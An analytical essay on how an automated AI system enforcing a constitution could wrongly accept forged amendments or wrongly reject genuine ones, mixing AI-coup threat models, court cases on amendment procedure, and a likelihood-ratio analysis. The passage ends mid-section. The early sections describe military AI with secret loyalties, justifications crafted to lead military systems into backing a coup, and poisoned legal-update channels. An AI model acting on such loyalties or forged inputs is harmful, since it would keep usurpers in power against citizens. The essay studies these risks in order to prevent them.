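# False acceptance and false rejection when an automated system judges constitutional amendments

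## Why a machine that enforces a constitution must judge its amendments

A constitution sets out who may govern and within what limits, and usually how people may amend it. Until now, officials, soldiers and judges have applied both sets of rules. An automated enforcer is an AI system or program that applies a constitution's rules and acts on them without needing officials to agree. The idea comes from recent work on how advanced AI might help someone seize a state. Officials have long used good sense to judge whether a reported amendment is real, but the designers of an automated enforcer must decide on what grounds it should accept one.

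In an invented state, AI systems run the armed forces and the administration, flying the drones, dispatching the police and paying salaries. A president must leave office after eight years, and the speaker of the legislature then takes over until an election. The legislature can amend the constitution by a two-thirds vote. Nine days before a president's eighth year ends, the systems receive a message through the official channel that the legislature has repealed the term limit by a two-thirds vote. A record of the vote and the usual signatures are attached. When the eight years run out, the president and the speaker will both issue orders to the army.

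The message contains a purported amendment, a change that someone presents to the enforcer as validly adopted, whether or not it was. The two-thirds threshold is the required majority, the level of support that the constitution demands. The legislature may have met and voted, or the president's staff may have forged the record. If they forged it, the president is a usurper, a person trying to change the constitution without the authority to do so. People disagree about how to classify the harder cases in between, such as a vote that legislators cast under threat, but the two simple cases are enough to show what can go wrong.

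| | The enforcer accepts the repeal | The enforcer rejects the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| **The repeal is genuine** | Correct acceptance: the president stays in office lawfully | False rejection: the army removes a lawful president, and the legislature's vote has no effect |
| **The repeal is fake** | False acceptance: the army keeps a usurper in office | Correct rejection: the president leaves on time and the speaker takes over |

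False acceptance means that the enforcer treats a fake amendment as genuine. False rejection means that it treats a genuine amendment as fake and so, in the constitution's name, overrules the body with the right to amend it.

No simple design avoids both false acceptance and false rejection. An enforcer that takes whatever text its operators load will accept every forgery loaded that way. An enforcer with a fixed text accepts no forgeries, but it wrongly rejects every amendment that a legitimate majority passes.

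### The case for automated enforcers

People propose such systems because they fear a worse outcome, in which one leader uses AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. If AI systems that obey one leader replace the soldiers, civil servants and workers, the leader no longer needs anyone's consent.

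One of the study's scenarios resembles the term-limit case. During a confrontation with a rival power, a military buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be obeyed, and the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first when the two conflict. In some circumstances the robots then carry out illegal orders that help a coup. The study recommends, among other measures, that developers' specifications require AI systems to follow the law, and that governments prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. It also recommends that autonomous military systems refuse some orders even when a commander insists they are legal.

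Legal scholars have developed the same idea under the name "law-following AI". The fullest proposal is *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025). *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a commentary on the proposal, explains that an AI agent should refuse an illegal action even when the action would serve the person it works for. The proposal borrows from the law that governs human agents, who keep their own duty to obey the law, so that an employer cannot profit by having someone else break it. In a shorter piece, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask governments to verify that AI agents obey the law, even when instructed otherwise, before entrusting them with public power.

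These proposals make the term-limit message harder to deal with, because an army that obeys the constitution needs to know what it currently says, while an army that obeys the president needs to know only who the president is. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research on building AI systems that follow the law, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) count it as a strength of the approach that the standard for the AI system changes when legislators amend or repeal a law. They also say that developers will have to get each change into the system, for instance by updating the legal databases it consults or the instructions it runs on. That update channel is an obvious target, because anyone who can write to the database can change which constitution the army enforces.

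Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a version of this attack in which military leaders could use AI to craft justifications that lead military systems to support a coup. A forged repeal may be the neatest such justification, because it does not require the enforcer to break any rule. An enforcer that accepts the forgery keeps the usurper in office by following what its records show to be the law.

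### What officials do with a doubtful amendment

Human officials face the same four outcomes, but they seldom have to decide in one step. A colonel who doubts the message can telephone someone in the legislature, ask for written confirmation, or find reasons to wait until she knows more. If she wrongly refuses, her colleagues can persuade her or her superiors can replace her, and if she obeys but learns a week later that no vote took place, she can stop.

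Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says this kind of refusal and foot-dragging helps keep a government accountable. It cites South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. According to the post, these refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe, though nobody can observe what would have happened if the commanders had obeyed.

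Correction can also come late. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk, Davidson recalls a military government in Ghana that handed power back because discontent had spread through much of society. The soldiers belonged to that society, and the country could not function without everyone else's cooperation. Davidson expects sufficiently capable AI to weaken this check, since a regime could use it to replace people who stop cooperating.

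The human check has a serious flaw, however, which Davidson describes by drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers in a coup want to avoid a bloodbath, so they tend to back whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to convince them that the coup will succeed. They capture the radio station and announce that it already has, or they gather the generals, declare that everyone present has agreed, and count on nobody objecting. A minority can win this way against an army that would have preferred the old government, because no officer can safely find out what the others think.

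A well-built enforcer would be immune to that trick, because news that everyone else has changed sides is poor evidence that two thirds of a legislature voted for something. So automation would close off one of the main ways in which coups succeed, but it would also remove the people who might notice that the enforcer had made a mistake. In the invented state, one judgement about one message replaces the separate judgements of thousands of officers and clerks. More generally, Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI's capacity to gather information and enforce rules to both strengthen and undermine legal institutions, and suggests that legal doctrine could become more centralised and more brittle.

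### Whether a machine can follow the law too closely

Filan argued to Davidson that countries can be too stable and people can follow the law too much, which is a fundamental objection to the approach. Part of his worry was that the law is often unclear. The US Constitution provides for an army and a navy but does not mention an air force, so Filan was only 90% confident that the US Air Force is constitutional, though he admitted the example was a bit silly. His more serious worry was about illegal change. The United States exists because part of the British state broke away illegally, and Filan thinks it is probably good that such things can sometimes happen. AI systems that hold everyone to the official law might prevent them.

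Davidson wanted to prevent coups without fixing today's rules forever. He had assumed that a sensible, nuanced version of the law would leave people enough room to change things together, perhaps including a legitimate way for a state to leave. He now conceded that in practice even this might lock in too much. But he also asked what happens if nobody decides the question. Suppose that California illegally declares independence, with the support of its own AI systems and most of the country. An automated military will either intervene or stay out, and its design will determine which, even if the designers never considered the case. "There's no default," he said. Today, the outcome would depend on a power struggle whose result nobody has fixed in advance.

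Davidson's reply also applies to the term-limit message. When the president and the speaker both issue orders, an army that does nothing leaves the result to whoever already holds the buildings. Earlier in the interview, Davidson said that a plotter with the secret loyalty of 10% of the AI forces could succeed if the other 90% were built to default to inaction in a crisis. His reply shows that designers will make a choice, knowingly or not, but not that they will choose well. He tentatively suggested instructing the AI to be wise and weigh everyone's interests, and having it predict how judges acting in good faith would decide.

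Filan's objection applies even to an enforcer that never misjudges an amendment, since such an enforcer would still have stopped the American colonists, who had no amendment to offer. Kolt and colleagues share some of this concern. They write that strict compliance can be unjust and that some lawbreaking, such as certain acts of civil disobedience, can be morally desirable. Citing the philosopher Seth Lazar, they call the "resistibility" of law a feature. They add that legislators have mostly written laws expecting partial enforcement, so perfect enforcement could be undesirable even if it became feasible.

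This makes a false rejection more harmful. Where people run the state, a majority whose amendment the authorities wrongly refuse can still strike or stop cooperating until the authorities give way. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that strikes and civil disobedience may lose their force once AI systems do the work. The amendment procedure may then be the majority's only remaining means of change, and a false rejection would block it.

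### How an error could become permanent

Mistakes by human officials tend not to last, because the people who made them retire or lose office and their successors reconsider the matter. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains why an institution that runs on AI might never reconsider its mistakes.

They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Once AGI exists, they argue, it would be feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They mostly leave aside how likely anyone is to build one.

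The argument starts from the claim that digital error correction can preserve a statement of goals without loss, and that copies in many places can survive any local disaster. AI systems can then do the work that an institution now has to give to people with their own ambitions, and developers can test those systems beforehand in simulated emergencies. A system that keeps learning may still drift, slowly coming to weigh its goals differently, so the institution can start a completely reset copy of the original whenever a hard case comes up. It can brief several copies in different ways, let them discuss the case, and take a majority vote to remove random deviations. Finally, an institution with uncontested economic and military power could watch for rivals and suppress them before they became a threat.

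Each of these safeguards protects whatever the institution holds at the time, including its mistakes. Suppose the enforcer in the invented state has accepted a forged repeal of the term limit. Error correction then preserves the forged text, and a reset copy that consults the stored constitution finds no term limit. Now suppose the repeal was genuine and the enforcer rejected it. A reset copy applies the same evidential standard, meaning how strong the proof must be that the legislature followed the procedure and reached the required majority, so it rejects the repeal again on the same proof. A vote among copies removes errors that differ from copy to copy but not errors that all the copies share, and copies of one system that read the same records will share many.

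The result in either case is lock-in, a state in which a rule or ruler can no longer be changed by those with the right to change it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the word more broadly, for any moment after which far fewer long-run futures remain possible. They see good uses for stability too, since liberal democracy may need some of it to survive in the long run. They also describe an arrangement that closely fits a constitution, in which an institution's values can change only through the decisions of certain people. An amendment procedure is meant to let those people, and no one else, change the constitution. A false acceptance lets someone else change it, and a false rejection blocks a change those people had the right to make.

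The estimate of millions of years applies to an institution that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers have set up and armed against outside threats. Neighbouring states might put an end to a single state's enforcer, and AGI may arrive well before anyone can make it stable in the required way. Even a much shorter lock-in, from either error, would matter to the people living under it. A false rejection is usually easier to reverse than a false acceptance. After a false rejection, the legislature can vote again and send better proof, and it is stuck only if the enforcer would refuse any proof it could realistically produce. After a false acceptance, the usurper commands the army and can use it to keep the legislature from meeting at all.

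The argument so far assumes a faithful enforcer, one that applies the rules it has, hides no loyalty to anyone and runs as its designers intended. Developers cannot yet guarantee this. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes making AI systems reliably refuse certain kinds of requests as an unsolved technical problem. The assumption is still useful because it separates disloyalty from error. An enforcer with a secret loyalty could keep the president in power despite having proof that no vote took place, and a faithful enforcer could do the same by mistake. Better training might remove the disloyalty, but even a faithful enforcer can judge whether two thirds of a legislature voted only from the evidence that reaches it.

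## What counts as wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting an amendment

An enforcer's designers must decide what the evidence has to prove before the enforcer can weigh it. Suppose nobody in the invented state forged anything, and the legislature met and repealed the term limit by a two-thirds vote. The constitution also requires the speaker to publish a proposed amendment a month before the vote, and the speaker's office forgot. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the repeal is genuine, and so about whether an enforcer that removes the president has made a mistake.

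Whether an amendment counts as genuine depends on which of three standards applies. Under a procedural standard, an amendment is genuine if the people with the power to amend the constitution followed the prescribed procedure and reached the required majority. Under a popular standard, it is genuine if a majority of the people wants the change, however the change came about. Under a combined standard, it must meet both conditions.

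| | A majority of the people wants the change | A majority does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| **The legislature followed the procedure** | Genuine under all three standards | Genuine under the procedural standard, fake under the popular and combined standards |
| **The legislature did not follow it** | Genuine under the popular standard, fake under the procedural and combined standards | Fake under all three standards |

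A properly passed repeal that most citizens want is genuine by either the procedural or the popular standard, and a forged repeal that most oppose is fake by either. The standards disagree when a repeal meets only one of them. If two thirds of the legislators lawfully repeal a term limit that most citizens want to keep, an enforcer that accepts the repeal is correct by the procedural standard but commits a false acceptance by the popular one. If most citizens want the repeal but the legislature skipped a required step, an enforcer that rejects it is correct by the procedural standard but commits a false rejection by the popular one. Two testers using different standards could therefore run the same enforcer on the same past amendments and report different error rates without either having miscounted.

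### Iowa's liquor amendment

In June 1882 Iowa voters approved, by a majority of about 30,000, a constitutional amendment banning the making and sale of alcoholic drinks. The following year, in *Koehler & Lange v. Hill*, the state's supreme court held that the amendment had never become part of the constitution. Justice Seevers explained that two successive legislatures had to agree to the same text before voters could decide on it, and that the first had to enter the text in the journals, the official records of each house's proceedings.

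The Senate's draft outlawed the sale of liquor "as a beverage, or to be used for such purpose". Senators then struck out "for such purpose", and the journal recorded no other deletion. According to the journal, the Senate passed a text that still contained the stray phrase "or to be used". Those words were missing from the official copy that the presiding officers and the governor signed, and from the text that the next legislature and the voters approved.

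The court chose the journal over the signed copy because the constitution required a journal entry but not a signature. The amendment's supporters suggested that the senators had dropped the phrase by common consent, and that the judges could ask people who had been there. Seevers called this "a startling proposition" and refused, holding that spoken testimony cannot contradict a written record. He also found that the House journal did not set out the Senate's text.

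Justice Beck, dissenting from Seevers, thought the apparent discrepancy was a clerical error. Reporters had copied the resolution when the Senate passed it and sent it to newspapers across the country. The public had debated it for more than two years without hearing of any difference. The original paper showed the words struck out, and half of the senators in the second legislature had also sat in the first.

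If Beck had the facts right, the court made a false rejection even by the procedural standard, because both legislatures and the voters had approved the same words. Seevers answered that the constitution required the journal entry so that the second legislature could know for certain what the first had agreed to. On that view, an accurate journal is one of the steps of the procedure as well as evidence that the other steps took place. The two judges therefore disagreed partly about whether the journal was a step in the procedure or only evidence of it. A designer who gives an enforcer access to several official records must likewise decide beforehand which record takes precedence and whether other evidence can correct it.

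The ruling did less harm than it might have because, as Seevers noted, the legislature could still ban liquor by ordinary law. Litigants nevertheless raised the amendment's validity again two years later, in *McMillen v. Blattner*.

### When a majority bypasses the procedure

Seevers also rejected the popular standard. Even if every adult in Iowa had voted for the amendment, he wrote, it would be invalid unless the vote was in "substantial accord" with the constitution's requirements. The amendment's supporters won a rehearing and argued that the courts should respect the change if a majority wanted it. They relied on Iowa's bill of rights, which declares that all political power is inherent in the people, who may alter or reform their government at any time.

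In *Koehler & Lange v. Hill*, Chief Justice Day, writing for the court, accepted that the people have a right to change their constitution, and said they can exercise it through the procedure in the existing constitution or by revolution. A revolution is peaceful only if its opponents give way. If they do not, the courts must settle the matter, or it will be settled by force.

His main example was Rhode Island, which in 1841 was still governed under a royal charter of 1663. Only landowners could vote, and the charter contained no procedure for amending it. Reformers called their own convention, wrote a constitution that gave the vote to adult male citizens after a year's residence, held a ballot on it, and announced that a majority had ratified it. The existing government refused to recognise the result. Thomas Dorr, whom the reformers had elected governor, led a failed armed attempt on the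 state arsenal and later received a life sentence for treason. Martin Luther, one of his supporters, sued the militiamen who had broken into his house, and offered the original ballots and voting registers as proof that the new constitution had majority support. The federal trial court refused to admit the evidence, and the United States Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *Luther v. Borden*.

Day used the episode to warn against civil disorder, but it also shows a practical weakness in the popular standard. The reformers organised the ballot, counted it and announced the result, and they stood to gain from it. They may well have been telling the truth, but a usurper who could not forge a two-thirds vote in a legislature could make the same kind of announcement. An enforcer would then have to decide whose count to believe, and for that it would need rules about who may vote, on what question,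 on which day and under whose supervision. If the constitution does not supply such a procedure, the enforcer has to invent one.

Rhode Island also shows a drawback of the procedural standard. If a constitution has no amendment procedure, every change to it counts as fake, however many people want it. The 1663 charter had none, so an automated system enforcing it would have been right, by that standard, to refuse any new constitution. In fact, the old government called a convention itself, and the state had a new constitution by May 1843.

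The founding of the United States is the most famous case of this kind. The Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, allowed changes only if Congress agreed and every state legislature confirmed them. The convention of 1787 drafted a replacement that would take effect among the ratifying states once special conventions in nine of the thirteen had approved it. The new government began work in 1789, before North Carolina and Rhode Island had ratified. An enforcer built to uphold the Articles would have rejected the new constitution. That would have been correct by the procedural standard, though few people now would call it the better result. By the popular standard, it would have been a false rejection if the conventions spoke for a majority, which is hard to know because most adults had no vote.

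In Day's terms, the founders carried out a successful revolution. This description is coherent, but it means that a designer who adopts the procedural standard is deciding that the enforcer will oppose revolutions, including good ones. Filan's worry about the American colonists, who had no amendment to offer, also applies to the framers of 1787.

The combined standard lets through the fewest changes, but it would have the enforcer test for public support even when the constitution doesn't require it. A legislature could complete every required step and still have its amendment rejected because of the enforcer's estimate of public opinion. Where a constitution already requires a referendum, a second test of popular support adds little. The procedural standard is the most workable of the three for an enforcer, mainly because procedural steps leave records. Its defenders should acknowledge that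 it will sometimes reject an amendment that a majority supports.

### Strict and substantial compliance

The procedural standard does not specify how strictly people must follow the procedure, and American state courts have disagreed about this. Under strict compliance, any departure from a required step makes the amendment void. Under substantial compliance, the amendment survives if the departure did not defeat the purpose of the step.

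The classic statement of the strict view is an Alabama case, *Collier v. Frierson*, which Day quoted at length. The legislature had proposed eight amendments and the voters had approved them, but the next legislature, which had to ratify them, left one out of its resolution by mistake. The Alabama court held that omitting any required step is fatal, and asked what purpose the requirements could have if the legislature could skip them. Seevers drew a related argument from the jurist Thomas Cooley, who had observed that legislatures come to ignore any constitutional rule that courts treat as optional. On this view, losing one good amendment over a mistake does less harm than teaching officials that the rules are optional.

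A case in Pennsylvania shows how much harm an oversight can cause. In 2018 a grand jury reported that more than 300 Catholic priests faced credible allegations of sexually abusing children, and that church leaders had hidden the abuse for so long that prosecutors could act on almost none of it. Legislators proposed an amendment giving survivors two years to sue, even if their original deadline had passed. The state constitution requires two successive legislatures to pass an amendment, and after the first passage the Department of State must publish it in two newspapers in every county before the next general election. The department forgot to do so, and the omission came to light only after the state House had approved the amendment a second time, by 187 votes to 15, as WHYY reported in *Child sexual abuse lawsuit 'window' in Pa. moves near referendum*.

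The Pennsylvania Office of State Inspector General's *Department of State's Failure to Meet its Constitutional Mandate* (2021) reconstructed what went wrong from 22 interviews and 227 gigabytes of staff emails and documents. It found no sign that the failure was deliberate. The department had no written procedure for tracking proposed amendments and no senior official in charge of them, and publication depended on a message that one office customarily sent to executives. Without emergency action or an ordinary statute, the legislature had to start again, and voters could not vote on the amendment before 2023.

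Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 1992 that failure to publish a proposed amendment on time was an incurable defect, in a case where only six of 118 newspapers had met the deadline. In 2020 it again required strict adherence to the constitution's amendment article. A more lenient test of substantial compliance might not have saved the survivors' amendment either, because the department had published nothing at all. To uphold it, a court would have had to find that voters knew enough about the proposal from other sources when they chose the next legislature.

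Starting again also turned out to be harder than it sounds. In February 2026, Huangpu (2026) reported in *GOP leaders must stop tying relief for childhood sexual abuse survivors* that Republican leaders in the state Senate had refused to advance the measure in recent sessions. That April, the law professor Marci Hamilton urged legislators to give up on an amendment and pass an ordinary statute, according to *Victims, advocates urge action on lookback window for abuse victims in Pa* (Hall, 2026). A legislature can usually respond to a rejection by voting again, but only if a majority still supports the amendment.

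The strongest objection to strict compliance is that if one missed notice is fatal, whoever has to publish the notice can block any amendment by doing nothing. Pennsylvania's officials were careless, but the rule would have had the same effect if they had been hostile. In the invented state, the speaker who failed to publish the repeal is also the person who takes over if the repeal fails. Defenders of strictness can reply that courts can punish officials who neglect their duties, as Pennsylvania's supreme court warned in 1937, but punishing the official does not revive the amendment.

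Beck's dissent in Iowa contains an argument in the spirit of substantial compliance. The constitution required the state to publish the liquor amendment for three months before the election on 11 October, but one weekly newspaper, the *Oskaloosa Herald*, printed it only twelve times, from 16 June to 1 September. Beck reasoned that the rule was meant to give people three months' notice, and that the *Herald*'s readers had received it because the first printing came well over three months before the vote. But judging whether a departure is harmless requires deciding what the step is for. This gives a judge or a machine a great deal of discretion, which a usurper could exploit by calling a missing step a formality.

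#### Virginia's redistricting amendment

Judges can agree that strict compliance is required and still disagree about the result, as Virginia's did in 2026. The state constitution requires the legislature to pass an amendment twice, with a general election for the House of Delegates in between, before voters decide on it. Democrats wanted an amendment that would temporarily let the legislature redraw the state's congressional districts. The legislature first passed it on 31 October 2025. Election day was 4 November, but early voting had begun on 19 September, and more than 1.3 million people, about 40% of the eventual total, had already voted.

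Virginia's legislature passed the amendment again early in 2026, and 51.7% of voters approved it on 21 April, according to Ballotpedia's *Virginia Supreme Court voids election results for Virginia redistricting referendum* (2026). On 8 May the state's supreme court voided the result by four votes to three. Justice Kelsey (2026) wrote for the majority in *Scott v. McDougle* that an election includes the whole period in which people cast ballots, so the legislature had first passed the amendment during the election, and no election had fallen between the two passages.

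Chief Justice Powell, dissenting in Kelsey, thought the legislature had complied strictly and needed no leniency. She reasoned that a general election takes place on one day. State law defines it as an election held on the Tuesday after the first Monday in November, and provides for early voting in the weeks "prior to any election". She added that the constitution protects voters from having to attend court during an election, so the majority's definition would make trials hard to hold for at least 90 days a year. The majority replied that the same word can have different meanings in different clauses.

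The case also tested the popular standard. The state's lawyers had persuaded the court not to rule until after the referendum, citing a 1912 precedent. When the judges then asked whether the yes vote affected the legality of the earlier steps, the state's lawyer agreed that it did not. Kelsey held that the margin of victory was irrelevant. Attorney General Jay Jones publicly took the other view, complaining that the ruling "silences the voices of the millions of Virginians who cast their ballots" (WYDaily, 2026).

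Kelsey made a further argument that weakens the appeal to those voters. The election between the two votes lets citizens choose delegates with the proposal in mind, so the people have a say both in that election and in the later vote on the amendment. He held that the second depends partly on the first, which the 1.3 million early voters had lost. If he is right, skipping the step damaged the evidence of popular support as well as the procedure. The argument has some force, but it does not show that the amendment lacked a majority in April, when everyone who voted knew what it was.

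Under the dissent's reading, the court falsely rejected an amendment that satisfied all three standards, while under the majority's reading it correctly rejected one that failed the procedural standard, and only someone applying the popular standard would call the rejection false. Good Morning America's *US Supreme Court denies Virginia Democrats' request to override state court* (2026) reports that the United States Supreme Court declined to intervene a week later, in a one-sentence order with no noted dissents. The ruling therefore stood, and the existing districts stayed in place for the November 2026 elections. Axios' *Supreme Court kills Virginia redistricting push* (2026) left open whether Democrats would try again before 2028.

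#### One vote short in South Korea

Some steps leave no room for substantial compliance. In 1954 the South Korean National Assembly voted on an amendment that would exempt the first president, Syngman Rhee, from the two-term limit. Passage required two thirds of the 203 members, or 135⅓, so the amendment needed 136 votes. It received 135. The presiding officer announced that it had failed, but two days later Rhee's party had the announcement reversed, arguing that 135⅓ rounds down to 135.

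By the procedural standard, this was a false acceptance. An advocate of substantial compliance could say that the amendment fell short by a third of a vote, but anyone who accepts 135 because it is close to 136 will have trouble explaining why 134 is not close enough. An enforcer that relied on the presiding officer's announcement would also have wrongly accepted the amendment, whereas one that received the count and did the division would not have.

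Of these cases, only Iowa's was a dispute about what had happened. Nobody seriously disputed the count in Seoul, the dates in Virginia, the missing notices in Pennsylvania or the ratifications after 1787. In those cases people disagreed about what the rules required, and raising the standard of evidence cannot reduce errors of that kind. Designers could reduce some of them by settling in advance which missed steps invalidate an amendment, which ones an official may repair and by what date, and what ambiguous terms such as "election" mean. They will not foresee everything. For example, early voting on today's scale did not exist when Virginians adopted the rule about an intervening election.

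### Genuine amendments that do harm

Kelsey spent the opening pages of his opinion on the evils of partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favour one party, but first warned that this background did not decide the case. The distinction matters for an enforcer because an amendment can be harmful without being fake. In 2013 the legal scholar David Landau gave the name "abusive constitutionalism" to the use of procedures for amending or replacing a constitution to make a state significantly less democratic. A leader with enough seats can win a genuine vote to remove a term limit or pack a court.

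Suppose 150 of the invented state's 200 legislators freely vote to abolish the term limit and postpone elections for 20 years. They debate in public, publish every notice on time, and sign sworn statements of how they voted. No evidential standard, however strict, will stop this amendment, because the evidence is true. A stricter standard might even favour it over better amendments, because a ruling party that controls the legislature, the archives and the election office can produce flawless paperwork, while a loose coalition that has just won its first majority may struggle to.

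Some courts strike down amendments for their content. India's Supreme Court held in 1973 that Parliament may not use its amending power to destroy the basic structure of the constitution. In 2010 Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped a referendum that would have let President Álvaro Uribe seek a third term, partly because of procedural irregularities and partly because of what the change would do. Supporters of such rulings argue that a majority should not be able to abolish the means by which later majorities could replace it. Opponents answer that the rulings give judges a veto over the people entitled to change the constitution, based on principles the judges define themselves.

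The Virginia amendment suggests how contested such judgements would be. Kelsey calculated that under the new map the party that had won about 47% of the vote at the last congressional election would hold 9% of the seats. The amendment's sponsors presented it as a response to redistricting in other states, and the ballot question was whether to "restore fairness". Each side could claim to be defending democracy. An enforcer with authority to reject undemocratic amendments would have had to choose between them. If it had wrongly rejected the amendment, it would have overruled a lawful majority, which is a false rejection by the procedural standard.

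A constitution can reduce this discretion by declaring certain clauses unamendable. An amendment that affects those clauses is then outside the power to amend and counts as fake under the procedural standard, however many people vote for it. The enforcer still has to read the new text and judge whether it affects a protected clause, and stronger proof of the vote would not help with that.

A vote that legislators cast under threat is harder to classify. The record of the vote may be accurate and every step complete, even though the legislators did not choose freely. Courts have sometimes declined to question such a record. Day discussed a case about Georgia's constitution of 1868, in which a litigant argued that Congress had forced the constitution on the state. The United States Supreme Court refused to inquire, because Congress had accepted the document as a voluntary act. An enforcer could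 follow that example, or its designers could make free voting one of the required steps. Whether legislators were threatened would then be a question of fact, and an evidential standard could apply to it. The proof would have to come from outside the record of the vote, which looks the same with or without threats.

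## How a stricter standard of evidence trades one error for the other

Once designers settle which steps make an amendment genuine, the enforcer still has to judge from imperfect evidence whether those steps took place. In the invented state, it might have a record of the vote, a set of signatures, and answers from the legislators it has reached. It could combine these into a single score that rises as the evidence for a genuine amendment gets stronger, and accept the amendment if the score is above a cut-off. The cut-off is the standard of evidence, and raising it makes the standard stricter.

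Raising the cut-off can only remove amendments from the set that the enforcer accepts. Some of those removed are fakes, so false acceptance becomes rarer, and others are genuine, so false rejection becomes more common. How many genuine amendments are rejected for each fake one excluded depends on how well the score separates the two groups, which designers can partly control.

### The likelihood ratio

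The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the amendment is genuine than if it is fake. Suppose the enforcer checks a purported amendment by verifying the signatures cryptographically and by asking a random sample of legislators whether they voted as the record shows. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Result of the two checks | Share of genuine amendments | Share of fakes | Likelihood ratio |
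|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures valid, legislators confirm | 80% | 1% | 80 |
| Signatures invalid, legislators confirm | 12% | 2% | 6 |
| Signatures valid, legislators do not confirm | 6% | 27% | 0.2 |
| Signatures invalid, legislators do not confirm | 2% | 70% | 0.03 |

In this example, usurpers often steal the signing keys, so an enforcer that accepted every amendment with valid signatures would accept 28% of the fakes, along with 86% of the genuine ones. An enforcer that relied on the legislators' answers would accept only 3% of the fakes and 92% of the genuine ones. The second rule is better on both counts, although neither is obviously stricter than the other.

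If the designers will tolerate a false acceptance rate of 3%, they can accept results in descending order of likelihood ratio until they reach that limit. This rule accepts the first two rows and rejects 8% of genuine amendments. Another rule could drop the second row, which would free two percentage points of false acceptance, and accept part of the third row instead. But two points would cover only two twenty-sevenths of the third row. The second rule would lose the 12% of genuine amendments in the second row and gain only about 0.4% from the third.

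In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) proved that, for any fixed rate of false acceptance, no test gives fewer false rejections than a cut-off on the likelihood ratio. The proof compares this test with any rival that has the same rate of false acceptance. Setting aside the evidence that both tests accept leaves some that only the ratio test accepts and some that only the rival accepts. Fakes produce these two sets of evidence with equal probability, *p*, because the two tests have the same total rate of false acceptance. If the cut-off is *c*, the evidence that only the ratio test accepts has a likelihood ratio of at least *c*, so genuine amendments produce it with a probability of at least *c* × *p*. The evidence that only the rival accepts has a ratio below *c*, so genuine amendments produce it with a probability of at most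 *c* × *p*. The ratio test therefore accepts at least as many genuine amendments as the rival.

Two tests with the same false alarm rate can differ in how often they miss a real effect, depending on the score they use. In one of the paper's examples, two tests use the same five measurements to detect whether a quantity varies more than it should, and each gives a false alarm 1% of the time. When the true spread is double the expected one, the better test misses it 42% of the time and the worse test misses it 49% of the time.

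Neyman and Pearson wanted "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep errors rare in the long run. They did not claim that a test could show whether a particular hypothesis is true. Their approach suits a designer, who has to fix a rule before any message arrives. But a country may amend its constitution a few dozen times in two centuries, and forged amendments are rarer still, so nobody can check a claimed error rate of one in a thousand by counting errors. Designers would have to estimate it from systems that make many more decisions.

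The odds that an amendment is genuine depend on both the likelihood ratio and the base rate, which is the share of purported amendments that are genuine. A likelihood ratio of 80 therefore does not by itself mean that the amendment is 80 times more likely to be genuine than fake. The theorem also doesn't determine where the cut-off should go. Neyman and Pearson compared this choice to Laplace's question of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner, which they thought depended on the consequences of each mistake.

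### Moving the cut-off and improving the evidence

A standard statistical model shows the size of the trade, again with invented numbers. Suppose that the scores of fake amendments follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of genuine amendments follow one centred on 3. Each curve has a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the scores in each group fall within 1 of its centre. Neyman and Pearson found that the best test in a case like this is a cut-off on the score, because the likelihood ratio rises with the score.

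A second group of genuine amendments, with scores around 5, represents a state that keeps better records.

| Cut-off | False acceptance | False rejection, genuine scores around 3 | False rejection, genuine scores around 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.02% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 54% | 3% |
| 4.75 | One in a million | 96% | 40% |

With genuine scores around 3, a cut-off of 1.5 falls halfway between the genuine and fake groups. The likelihood ratio there is 1, meaning the evidence is equally probable under either kind of amendment. At a cut-off of 2.33, the enforcer accepts an amendment only if the evidence is at least 12 times more probable under a genuine amendment than under a fake. At 3.09, the ratio must be at least about 118. The enforcer rejects a quarter of genuine amendments at 2.33 and more than half at 3.09, even though both standards sound reasonable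 for changing a constitution.

The trade-off also gets worse as the cut-off rises. Moving from 1.5 to 2.33 removes 5.7 percentage points of false acceptance and adds about 18 points of false rejection. Moving from 2.33 to 3.09 removes only 0.9 points of false acceptance and adds about 28 points of false rejection. An enforcer strict enough to accept only one forgery in a million would reject 96% of genuine amendments, so the text would be nearly fixed.

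Better evidence reduces false rejection at every cut-off. At 3.09, false rejection falls from 54% to 3%, while false acceptance stays at 0.1% whichever group of genuine amendments the enforcer faces. With the better evidence, the designers could also lower the cut-off to 2.5, which would bring both errors to about 0.6%. A stricter cut-off alone could not do this, because it reduces false acceptance only by increasing false rejection.

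More records can provide better evidence. Random errors in separate records tend to cancel out, so the distance between the two groups, measured in spreads, grows with the square root of the number of records. Three independent records that each separate the groups by 3 spreads together separate them by about 5.2. The records must be independent, however. Three copies of a file from the same archive contain the same mistakes, and someone who alters the original before the archivist copies it alters all three.

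### Why required checks multiply

Many real procedures use a list of checks instead of an overall score, and an applicant who fails any one check is rejected. Designers may like this arrangement for an enforcer because each check blocks a way of forging an amendment, and adding another seems cautious.

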